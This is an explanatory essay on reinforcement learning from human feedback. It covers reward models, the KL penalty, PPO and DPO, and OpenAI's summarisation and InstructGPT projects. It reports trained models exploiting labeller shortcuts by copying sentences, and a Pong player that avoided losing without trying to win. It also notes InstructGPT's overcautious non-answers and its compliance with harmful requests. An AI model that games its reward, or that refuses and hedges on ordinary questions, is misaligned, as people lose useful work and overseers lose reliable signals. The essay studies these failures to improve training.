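# Training language models on human judgements of good and bad answers

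## How a human judgement becomes part of a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that score well on a reward learned from human judgements. A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Drawing one token after another produces an answer. Developers first train the network to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model most of its knowledge but does not make it easy to use for answering questions. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then scraps of loosely related web text.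 Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, replies with the name and his dates in office, then stops.

Another weakness of prediction is that it rewards whatever people commonly write, true or false. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A good model should be able to identify the misconception but should not repeat it in half of its answers.

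Human judgements provide information about which answers people prefer, which a model doesn't get from learning to predict text. A labeller, who may be a paid worker, an expert or an ordinary chatbot user, writes an answer, chooses between two answers, or marks one as good or bad. Developers use a dataset of these labels to train a second model to predict what labellers like. This step is supervised learning, which fits a model to examples with known answers. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, then trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

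The method in its present form dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games and chose the better clip in each pair. The researchers fitted a reward function to these choices and trained the robot or game player to maximise it. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour, although nobody had written a formula for a backflip.

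OpenAI applied the design to language models, most visibly in InstructGPT and then ChatGPT. It is now one part of what developers call post-training. According to Lambert, they use RLHF alongside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check the result, such as the answer to a mathematics problem.

### One prompt and two answers

In *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert uses a prompt that can illustrate the whole pipeline. It asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. The language model being trained, called the policy, produces two answers. Answer A attributes the colour to Rayleigh scattering, in which molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Answer B says only that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff".

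A labeller reads answers A and B side by side and picks A. The prompt, both answers and the choice go into the dataset. Many labelling screens offer a graded scale, such as five points from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", or eight points with no tie. But Lambert notes that developers have often reduced the grade to a plain A or B before training.

The record leaves out the labeller's reason. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians that shares its title with Lambert's book, gives a real example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgements on many models. The question was who the South African president is. One model answered only "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking the latest sources. The person preferred the second answer, which was more up to date but also longer and more cautious.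 The label counts in favour of all these qualities at once. A model can learn which of them the labellers cared about only from further comparisons, in which a long answer is wrong or a short one is right.

The choice is also relative, since answer A only has to be better than answer B. Lambert points out that a dataset may well contain pairs in which both answers are wrong. A model can still learn from such a pair, because one wrong answer may be clearer or less wrong than the other.

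### Demonstrations, comparisons and marks

Labels come in three kinds, and each has its own loss, the number that training tries to make small.

A demonstration is an answer that a person writes for the model to imitate. Suppose the labeller, instead of choosing, had written a sentence about Rayleigh scattering. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the policy to reproduce that sentence, using the same loss as pretraining:

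loss = −Σ log π(next token | prompt and earlier tokens)

Here π stands for the probabilities the policy assigns, the sum runs over the tokens of the written answer, and the logarithms are natural. If the policy gives the demonstrator's next token a probability of 10%, that token adds 2.30 to the loss. At 50% it adds 0.69, and at 90% only 0.11. Each training step changes the network's parameters slightly to lower the total loss. The tokens of the prompt usually do not count, so that the policy learns to write answers rather than prompts. Every token of the answer counts, whether or not it is correct, so training pushes the policy to reproduce a wrong date in a demonstration as strongly as a right one.

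Writing good answers is slow and expensive, and people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written. These are the usual reasons for collecting comparisons, which are judgements about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. They generally build it from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with a layer that has one output.

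The link between these numbers and the labeller's choices comes from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assigns each competitor a hidden strength, and a competitor's chance of winning is its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength of an answer is e raised to its score r, then

P(labeller prefers A to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

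where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. The reward model's loss on one comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice the labeller made:

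loss = −log σ(r_good − r_bad)

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 0.5. The gap of 1.5 predicts an 82% chance that a labeller prefers A. The loss is −log 0.82, or 0.20, if the labeller picks A, and −log 0.18, or 1.70, if the labeller clicks on B by mistake.

Each label changes the score gap in proportion to the probability that the reward model gave to the other outcome. When the gap is 1.5 in favour of A, the model gives A a probability of 0.82, so a label for A widens the gap in proportion to 0.18 and a label for B narrows it in proportion to 0.82. One unexpected label therefore has about four and a half times the effect of one expected label. If 82 in every 100 labellers choose A, these effects balance and the gap stays at 1.5, which is the log odds of a labeller choosing A. If every labeller chooses the same answer, there is no balance point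 and the gap can keep growing. Developers typically train a reward model on each comparison only once, because reward models overfit easily.

This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 2.0 and 0.5 give the same loss as 102.0 and 100.5. A reward model trained only on comparisons therefore has no fixed score above which answers are acceptable. The formula also treats a mistake on an obvious pair as almost impossible, but human labellers do make such mistakes. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that the person answered at random 10% of the time.

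The Bradley–Terry formula is a convenient approximation that rests on a strong assumption, that one number can represent how much people like an answer. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists several ways this assumption fails. Preferences drift while people are labelling, depend on framing, and can be circular on complicated questions, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. They also have many dimensions, which the score reduces to one.

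A mark is a judgement of one answer by itself, such as a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Here the model has to predict the probability p that a person marks the answer as good, which it can do by passing its score through the same function, p = σ(r). The loss is binary cross-entropy:

loss = −[m log p + (1 − m) log(1 − p)]

with m equal to 1 for a good mark and 0 for a bad one. A score of 2.0 predicts a good mark with probability 88%. The loss is 0.13 if the mark is indeed good and 2.13 if it is bad. Unlike comparisons, marks give the score a zero point: above it, the model expects more good marks than bad. They are also cheap, because a user who has read a single answer can give one. Developers use the same loss for right-or-wrong labels on mathematical solutions, where one common design copies the verdict on the whole solution to each of its tokens.

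The drawback of marking each answer good or bad is that two labellers may agree about which answer is better but draw the line in different places. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. When they used a program in place of the person, fitting the reward function to comparisons worked much better than fitting it to numerical scores on simulated robots, but neither was reliably ahead on Atari games. The program's scores were exact, so human inconsistency cannot explain the robot result. The likelier cause is that the robots' rewards varied widely in size, which makes them hard to fit. Inconsistent human scores would add to the difficulty. A good-or-bad mark avoids the problem of size, but labellers may still disagree about where to draw the line.

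Each of the three losses is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what a person actually did, whether that was writing a word, choosing an answer or pressing a button. All three belong to supervised learning, and Liu and colleagues show that in the simplest case, fitting a reward model to comparisons is logistic regression, a standard statistical method.

### What reinforcement learning maximises

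A reward model can score an answer that no person has read. That is the reason for building one, since reinforcement learning needs far more trials than people could judge one by one. It would be natural to go on and train the policy to get the highest possible score. Developers add a restraint, and maximise

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. It is the average, over the answers that the policy now writes, of log(π/π_ref), and it is zero when the two models agree. The number β sets the price of moving, and the whole second term is the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for having it. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned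 from, so the policy should stay near them. The penalty also preserves variety, where a policy free to chase the score might end up giving one high-scoring answer every time.

This objective has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by an exponential of the score:

π(answer) ∝ π_ref(answer) × exp(r/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; dividing by the sum over all possible answers, usually written Z, makes the probabilities add up to one.

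Suppose answers A and B are the only possible replies about the sky, and before training the policy gives A, the good answer, 20% of the time and B 80%. The scores are 2.0 and 0.5 as before, and β is 1. For A, 0.2 × e^2.0 is 1.48. For B, 0.8 × e^0.5 is 1.32. Dividing each by their sum gives new probabilities of about 53% for A and 47% for B.

The best policy still gives the worse answer nearly half the time because giving answer A more often would add more penalty than reward. The untouched policy has an average reward of 0.80 and no penalty. A policy that always gave answer A would have a reward of 2.0 and a penalty of 1.61, for a net of 0.39, which is worse than not training at all. The best policy, which gives A 53% of the time, has a reward of 1.29 and a penalty of 0.26, for a net of 1.03. Lowering β weakens the penalty, so the share of A rises to 83% at a β of 0.5 and to practically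 100% at 0.1. At a β of 5 the share barely moves from the untouched policy's, reaching 25%.

The formula works the same way when the reward is wrong. If the reward model had learned the reversed scores, 0.5 for A and 2.0 for B, the same calculation would lower A from 20% to 5%. A single misclick will not reverse the scores, because other labels outweigh it, but a habit that most labellers share could.

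The starting probabilities also matter, because reinforcement learning under this objective reweights answers the reference model can already write. With β at 1, an answer to which the reference model gives one chance in a million would need a score nearly 14 points above its rivals' to become as likely as they are. This is one reason developers usually begin with demonstrations, which make the policy more likely to produce reasonable answers before labellers choose among them.

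### The models in a training run

Nobody can apply the formula directly to a real language model, because Z is a sum over every answer the model could write. Instead, a training run approaches the solution by sampling answers and adjusting the policy a little at a time, and it keeps several models in memory to do so.

| Model | What it does | During reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the answers; becomes the finished model | Trained |
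| Reference model | Supplies the probabilities from which the KL penalty measures movement | Frozen |
| Reward model | Gives each finished answer a score | Normally frozen; training on human labels came earlier |
| Value model | Predicts, partway through an answer, the reward still to come | Trained; only some algorithms need it |
| Extra reward models or judges | Score other qualities, or assess answers under written instructions | Normally frozen |

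The value model and the reward model are easy to mix up, since both are usually language models that output a single number. In InstructGPT, the value model started as a copy of the reward model. The reward model has already learned from people's labels, whereas the value model learns during the run from the policy's own attempts and their scores.

A judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to assess an answer, or to compare two and finish with a verdict of A, B or a tie. Lambert reports that judges tend to do worse than purpose-built reward models on tests of agreement with known preferences, though they cost less to set up and developers use them widely. A judge needs no labels for the specific task. Its standards come from its prompt and its earlier training, part of which probably used human labels too.

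### Proximal policy optimisation

The best-known early systems used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced for simulated robots and video games. Applied to a language model, PPO repeats a short cycle. The policy answers a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and the run subtracts the KL penalty token by token. The value model's predictions then help to divide credit among the tokens. Suppose the value model predicts a final reward of 1.1 after the opening words of an answer about the sky, and the prediction rises to 1.7 once the word "Rayleigh" appears. In the simplest version of the calculation, that word gets a credit of 0.6, known as its advantage. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest, and the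 cycle starts again with fresh answers.

"Proximal" refers to a limit on how far each cycle can move the policy. Generating answers takes a lot of compute, so PPO makes several passes over the same batch, and with each pass the batch resembles the updated policy's output less. The algorithm tracks the ratio between a token's new probability and its probability when the batch was sampled. Once this ratio leaves a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2, in the rewarded direction, moving it further that way no longer increases the training objective. For example, if a rewarded token had a probability of 20% when the batch was sampled, raising it to 24% increases the objective, but raising it further does not.

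Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the method on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale on which 0 is a policy acting at random and 1 is the best result. The clipped version averaged 0.82. A version with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74 at its best setting. A version with neither averaged −0.39, below random behaviour, because it failed badly on one task. These results are evidence that some restraint is necessary, but they are a poor guide to how much a language model needs because they come from tiny networks controlling simulated robots.

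Clipping measures its band from the policy at the start of each cycle, so the policy can change a great deal over thousands of batches. The KL penalty is still needed because it discourages the policy from moving far from the reference model, which is the policy as it was before reinforcement learning began.

Newer algorithms often omit the value model, which saves the memory another large network would need. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each one with the average of the others. If four answers score 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and 0.5, the best has an advantage of 2.0 − 0.67 = 1.33, and every token in that answer gets this same advantage. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), popular for training models to reason, works similarly. Lambert adds that many training runs with verifiable rewards now drop the KL penalty entirely. That seems consistent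 with the first reason for the penalty, because a reward model learned from people may become less accurate as the policy's style changes, while a program that checks arithmetic does not.

### Rejection sampling and direct preference optimisation

PPO is elaborate, and there are simpler ways to put the same labels to work.

Rejection sampling uses the reward model without reinforcement learning. The policy generates many answers to each prompt (Lambert suggests 10 to 30 or more), the reward model scores them, and supervised fine-tuning trains the policy on the best. If the policy explains the sky well only 20% of the time, ten attempts have an 89% chance of including at least one good explanation, so even a mediocre policy can supply good examples, provided the reward model scores them highly. But generating more answers also makes it more likely that one will get a high score it doesn't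 deserve and be selected for training.

How developers select answers affects what the policy learns. If they take the best answer to each prompt, every prompt gets one example. If they take the highest-scoring answers across the whole batch, some prompts can get two examples and others none, which in practice tilts the training data towards easy prompts. Developers can also skip the fine-tuning and show the user the highest-scoring of several answers. This is called best-of-N sampling, and it leaves the policy unchanged.

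Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the opposite economy. It keeps the comparisons and does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the exact solution given above and solved it for the reward:

r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z

A reward is therefore equivalent to a statement about how far the best policy has moved from the reference model. The awkward term Z depends only on the prompt and is the same for both answers, so when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other, Z disappears. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy and the reference model:

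loss = −log σ(β log[π(good)/π_ref(good)] − β log[π(bad)/π_ref(bad)])

The sky example shows the equivalence. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero, the predicted chance that the labeller prefers A is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. At the solution found earlier, A has risen from 20% to 53% and B has fallen from 80% to 47%. The logarithms are then 0.97 and −0.53, a gap of 1.50, so the predicted chance is 82% and the loss is 0.20. These figures match the reward model's but were reached without one, which is why the paper's title continues *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*.

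Each DPO step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, and gives more weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly. Without this weighting, the language model could degenerate. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did as well as PPO or better in experiments on controlling sentiment, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

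DPO is simpler, but in its basic form the policy learns only from pairs that already exist, whereas under PPO it keeps writing new answers and receives a score for each. It therefore matters a good deal which model wrote the pairs. Labels on answers from the current policy or a very recent version of it are called on-policy data, and Lambert considers them especially valuable. When the pairs came from a model that was no longer available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned their reference model on the preferred answers to bring it closer to that model. Liu and colleagues conclude from recent theory that neither approach is better in general. A separate reward model can make better use of scarce data and work better when the assumptions are somewhat wrong, while DPO suits cases in which the policy can represent the labellers' preferences well.

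### The labeller's distance from the finished model

Under DPO a labeller's choice acts on the policy directly, whereas under PPO it acts through a reward model. Supervised learning on the labelled dataset produces the reward model, and reinforcement learning then uses that model's scores to train the policy, with no further human judgements. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the prompts for InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage came "without any human labels". The labeller who preferred the answer about Rayleigh scattering does not judge the many new answers that the policy tries out during the run. The reward model scores them, using what it learned from that choice and thousands like it.

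Better labels may not always give better models. In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The labels came from a program that knew the true score of the game, so labellers' misjudgements could not affect the result. Even so, on the game Pong the trained player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. The reward function had learned only part of the game from the early clips, and the player later reached situations that no label had covered.

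Overtaking is hard to discover by chance in the racing game Enduro. The human labellers tended to reward any progress towards it, even when no overtaking followed, so their labels did not match the game's true score. The resulting player still achieved a higher true score than one that a standard algorithm had trained on that score directly, apparently because the labels rewarded the steps that lead to a higher score. This result comes from a single run of one game.

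Lambert writes in passing that "models are only as good as their data", and most people who pay for labels would probably agree, but it is unclear in what sense the quality of the labelled dataset limits the quality of the model. Scattered mistakes may cancel out when a reward model fits many labels at once, but a preference that most labellers share will not. Even flawless labels give no protection in situations they do not cover.

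## OpenAI's summarisers and InstructGPT, 2019 to 2022

Between 2019 and 2022 OpenAI ran three projects that took RLHF from simulated robots to a product with paying customers. The 2019 and 2020 projects trained models to write summaries, and the 2022 project trained InstructGPT to follow almost any kind of instruction. Some researchers, including Paul Christiano and Jeffrey Wu, worked on all three, and they changed how they collected labels as they went.

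### Summarisers that learned to copy

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started from a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In two of their four tasks, the model had to continue a passage from a book in a particular style, either "positive and happy" or vividly descriptive. In the other two, it had to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, or posts from the discussion site Reddit, whose users often end a long post with their own summary, headed "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). For each prompt, a labeller saw four answers and picked the best. The labellers were freelancers working through Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. For each task, the researchers gave the company a few lines of instructions and up to about 100 examples they had labelled themselves.

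On the style tasks, labellers preferred continuations from the model trained on 5,000 labels to the original model's 88% of the time for positive text and 86% of the time for descriptive text. Raising the number of labels to 20,000 brought no clear improvement. In 77% of comparisons, labellers also preferred the positive continuations to those of a model whose reward came from a classifier of Amazon reviews.

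Summaries took 60,000 labels and turned out differently. The trained model mostly selected sentences from the source and wrote hardly any of its own. It copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. It selected fairly well where to copy from. Its summaries began with the first three words of the news article 78% of the time, but only 1% of the time when the article opened with a label such as "Winner:".

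Copying did help with accuracy. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset, and the copying model's were accurate in 26 cases on Reddit and 29 on news. For a model trained by supervised fine-tuning on human-written summaries, the figures were 8 and 19. That model paraphrased, but it often swapped names or joined parts of different sentences into something false. The researchers had told labellers to mark down information that did not appear in the source, but had not warned them against copying. In this respect the labels followed the instructions, and the model learned to write the kind of summary that labellers rated highly.

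Labellers preferred the copying model's summaries to the human-written ones on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They even preferred the first three sentences of the source, copied unchanged, to the human-written summary on 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles. The researchers disagreed. They found the human-written summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message, so accuracy alone does not explain the labellers' preferences. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) attributes the difference to labellers wanting to work quickly, since checking whether a summary copies the source is much quicker than judging whether it captures the point.

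The agreement rates fit this explanation. Two people choosing the best of four answers at random would agree 25% of the time. On the positive-text task, a researcher and a labeller agreed 44% of the time, and two labellers agreed 38%. Random label error, meaning mistakes with no consistent direction, would produce this pattern, because labellers who stray from a common standard in different ways match it more often than they match one another. On Reddit summaries, however, two labellers agreed 46% of the time, while a researcher and a labeller agreed only 38%. The labellers apparently shared a criterion that the researchers did not. That suggests systematic label error, meaning mistakes that lean the same way, which more labels of the same kind do not remove.

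This evidence is only suggestive. The figures involving researchers come from a sample of 100 questions, with margins of error of about five percentage points. The paper's main text also contradicts its appendix, giving the rates between labellers as the rates between researchers and labellers. The figures above come from the more detailed table in the appendix.

### Why nobody noticed in time

The project collected most of its summary labels online, meaning during training. It sent the policy's newest answers to labellers, received their choices about 30 minutes later, and periodically retrained the reward model from scratch on all the labels so far, to keep it accurate as the policy's answers changed. Online labelling made no difference on the style tasks. On summaries, labellers preferred the online version about 65% of the time over one trained on the same number of labels, all collected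 on the original model's answers.

The speed made it hard to check the labels. By the time a worker's poor performance showed up, some of that worker's choices had already gone into the reward model, and the researchers often discovered a drop in quality only after a training run. Scale AI's main check was to mix in questions on which several trusted labellers had already agreed, and to remove freelancers who did badly on them. This can catch careless individuals, but not a shortcut that the trusted labellers also take.

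Ziegler and colleagues concluded that data quality was the limiting factor in their experiments. Adding labels did not consistently improve their models, which is consistent with that conclusion. On Reddit, labellers preferred the model trained on 60,000 labels to the one trained on 15,000, but preferred it to the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. On news, the 60,000-label model beat the 30,000-label model but not the 15,000-label one. Each model came from a single run, so much of this variation may be noise.

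The researchers concluded that they should collect labels in large batches, with time between batches to check quality, and ask less ambiguous questions. A labeller choosing among four flawed summaries has to weigh an inaccuracy in one against an omission in another, and honest people will weigh them differently. The researchers suggested asking labellers to describe what is wrong with a summary or to correct it, since two people who disagree about which problem is worst may still agree that both problems are real.

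They had already abandoned scores from 1 to 10, which differed between labellers and drifted as the model's answers changed. If most scores were 7 or 8, a worker could also pass the quality filter with a simple strategy that involved little reading.

### A sign error

One failure in the 2019 project came from the code rather than the labels. While reorganising it, someone introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so training pushed the policy towards low scores. Normally this would have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the model kept writing natural language as it learned to produce the answers that labellers liked least. Because the instructions for the positive-text task had told labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent.

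The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only when it had finished. They suggested that any labeller should be able to halt training, as any worker on a Toyota production line can by pulling a cord. The labellers were reading the model's output as it got worse, so they would have been well placed to stop the run.

This case clearly shows that good labels do not guarantee a good model. The labels contained good information about what people found offensive, but training used it to produce offensive text, so more accurate labels would not have helped.

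### The labelling protocol of 2020

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to Reddit summaries and reorganised the labelling. They first compared many summaries themselves, then hired a few labellers and discussed disagreements with them. After that, they wrote instructions for a larger group, which they recruited through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge.

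New labellers went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some of these, the researchers immediately showed them which summary they had chosen themselves and why. The researchers kept labellers who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and later dismissed the weakest. They paid by the hour rather than by the comparison, which reduced the incentive to rush. Labellers could ask questions in a shared chat room or during office hours, and researchers sometimes discussed disagreements with them by video call.

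The 2019 instructions had described a good summary in three short lines. The new ones listed six qualities in rough order of importance: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the same purpose as the post, brevity and matching the post's style. They came with worked examples and a glossary of Reddit slang.

The task changed too. Before seeing the post, labellers read each summary and wrote down what it seemed to mean. The researchers found that this exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story would miss. It probably also made the earlier shortcut of looking for copied sentences harder, because labellers had not yet seen the source. Labellers then compared two summaries on a nine-point scale of confidence.

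The researchers collected labels in large batches and retrained their models on the accumulated data between batches. Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, so that the researchers could measure agreement and show labellers where they differed from others. Most batches also repeated one type of comparison, between an early model's summaries and human-written ones, to check whether the labellers' standards were drifting. The standards stayed roughly constant. Collecting labels in batches has since become normal practice, and Lambert describes vendors delivering them weekly.

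### Did the labels get better?

On one subset of the 2020 comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. These rates are far higher than those of 2019, partly by chance, because two people choosing at random between two summaries agree half the time. Subtracting the chance rate from each agreement rate, then dividing by the difference between 100% and the chance rate, puts both years on a scale from 0% (random choice) to 100% (perfect agreement).

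| Pair judging Reddit summaries | 2019, best of four | Corrected for luck | 2020, better of two | Corrected for luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 61% | 48 | 73% | 46 |
| A researcher and a labeller | 38% | 17 | 77% | 54 |
| Two labellers | 46% | 28 | 69% | 37 |

The correction is rough, partly because the 2020 rates leave out comparisons in which someone had no preference. Still, researchers agreed with each other about equally well in both years, which suggests that the task had not become much easier. The labellers' corrected agreement with researchers tripled and now exceeded their agreement with one another, so there was no longer any sign of a shared habit among the labellers.

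The labels still contained a good deal of random error. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the weakest labellers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best labellers on the easiest. Researchers who had discussed a comparison agreed about 95% of the time, so some of the disagreement came from oversights rather than differences in taste. Taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the researchers collected only one label for most comparisons so that they could cover more summaries.

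Later tests on the data support that choice. Removing low-confidence labels made the reward model less accurate, and removing workers with poor agreement rates did not help. Even weak labels contained some information. This is evidence against a simple version of the idea that label quality limits the model, in which every doubtful label does harm. But the researchers had already trained and screened these workers, so the tests are weak evidence about what would happen with the labels of 2019.

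### Better than the human-written summaries

The finished dataset contained 64,832 comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues used it to train RLHF models of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Labellers preferred the smaller model's summaries to the ones Reddit users had written 61% of the time, and the larger model's about 70% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a supervised model, trained to imitate those users and ten times the size of the smaller RLHF model, only 43% of the time.

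Length explains some of this, because the trained models wrote longer summaries, which can cover more. After a statistical adjustment for length, the larger model still won about 65% of the time. The reward model also favoured length more than the people it learned from did. When a labeller had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the shorter version about three-quarters of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only about two-thirds of the time.

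The human-written summaries used for comparison were also of modest quality. People had added them to their own posts, which were mostly about relationships. Labellers gave full marks for overall quality to only 23% of them, compared with 45% of the larger RLHF model's summaries. Still, the result shows that a model trained on comparisons can surpass the demonstrations it started from.

Like the 2019 labellers, the new ones preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary. This time the researchers read a sample of 143 judgements with the labellers' explanations, and looked closely at the 20 in which the copied sentences had won by the widest margins. In 13, the human-written summary left out a key point, often because its author had assumed that the reader could see the headline. In 10, it included information that was not in the article. The researchers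 decided that the labellers had been reasonable. Poor reference summaries may therefore explain some of what looked like bad labelling in 2019, at least for news. But on Reddit posts, the new labellers rated simple copying poorly.

### What the contrast leaves open

Too much else changed between the two projects to conclude that better labels produced the better summariser. The 2020 models were larger and newer. The researchers also filtered the Reddit posts, limited the length of the human-written summaries, asked for a choice between two answers instead of four, and altered the reinforcement learning.

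The starting point matters most for explaining why the copying disappeared. The main 2019 models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, whereas the 2020 policy first learned to imitate human-written summaries. OpenAI had also tried imitation first in 2019, and with the old labels it reduced whole-sentence copying on Reddit posts from 71% to 6%. So the new labels may have had little to do with the change. But the 2019 labellers preferred the main model, which copied more, to this one 80% of the time, and this one was accurate in only 11 of 30 cases. A stronger model that could paraphrase without making things up would have given even hurried labellers a better alternative to choose.

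The agreement rates are good evidence that the labels improved between 2019 and 2020, and the comparison with supervised models is good evidence that training on them helped. It is unknown how much of the benefit came from the better labels, because nobody trained the 2020 models on labels collected in the 2019 way. The researchers also did not compare their method with supervised training on demonstrations of equal cost. Labelling took thousands of hours, and they could not afford as many again for people to write excellent summaries for a supervised model to imitate.

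### Forty contractors and three datasets

For InstructGPT, OpenAI applied the same approach to the requests customers sent to GPT-3, its 175-billion-parameter model. Nearly half of these prompts asked for original text, such as a story or an advertisement. Others asked for ideas, facts, rewriting or conversation. Some involved sensitive subjects, so the labellers needed judgement as well as care.

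Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a four-part screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers compared these flags and rankings with their own. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers aimed for 75% agreement on the flags and rankings and a score of 6 on the written answers, but they treated these as soft cut-offs and made the final choice by judgement. They asked about cultural groups because they wanted a varied team but could not legally hire on demographic grounds.

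The project built three datasets, one for each stage of training.

| Training stage | Prompts written by labellers | Prompts from customers | What labellers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of several answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Labellers had to write most of the early prompts because GPT-3's users seldom phrased requests as instructions. The number of demonstrations overstates how many separate instructions the labellers wrote. They often wrote one instruction with several example answers, and the researchers turned it into several training items by showing the model different selections of the examples. The demonstrations for labeller-written prompts averaged only 38 tokens.

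For the reward model, a labeller saw between four and nine answers to a prompt. The labeller first rated each answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice, then ranked all the answers, with ties allowed. Ranking K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so reading one prompt let a labeller supply 6 comparisons from four answers or 36 from nine. The dataset held between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before the researchers dropped the ties.

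These pairs are not independent, however. If a labeller ranks the worst of nine answers first, that one mistake reverses eight pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model also overfitted in a single pass through the data, because each answer appeared in up to eight pairs. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses, so that a prompt with nine answers counted no more than a prompt with four. This also saved computation, because the reward model had to score each answer only once.

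### Helpfulness first, truth first

The aims of labelling can conflict, for instance when a user asks for something harmful. When contractors labelled the training data, the researchers told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". They explained that doing the same in training would have meant deciding when a model should refuse, which they left for later. The instructions printed in the paper, which Lambert calls a popular example for people commissioning labels, are those for the final evaluation, not for labelling the training data.

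InstructGPT usually followed instructions, even when doing so could cause harm, and its developers called this perhaps its greatest limitation. When a prompt explicitly asked for toxic text, its output was more toxic than GPT-3's. This could happen without any labeller making a mistake, because the labellers judged answers by helpfulness during training, while the researchers wanted a model that was good by a different standard.

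Helpfulness and truthfulness did not always conflict. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only the text provided, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained invented information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. An invented fact usually makes a summary both less helpful and less true, so labellers who put helpfulness first would still tend to mark it down.

Another instruction, to reward humility about uncertain claims, seems to have made InstructGPT too cautious. When it was asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, its answer was that there was no way to predict the result accurately, followed by a list of the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the instruction was partly responsible. If labellers tended to favour cautious answers, the reward model could learn to score caution highly even when the answer was obvious. The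 researchers did not test this explanation.

The InstructGPT paper gave a different explanation for a similar mistake. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories. Few training prompts contained a false premise, so labellers had rarely had the chance to reward a model for rejecting one. Labelling the existing prompts more carefully would not have supplied the missing examples.

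The researchers at first asked labellers whether an answer was potentially harmful, but labellers could not answer this well because they had to guess how a customer would use the answer. The researchers replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the text contained violence or insulted a protected group.

### A small model against a large one

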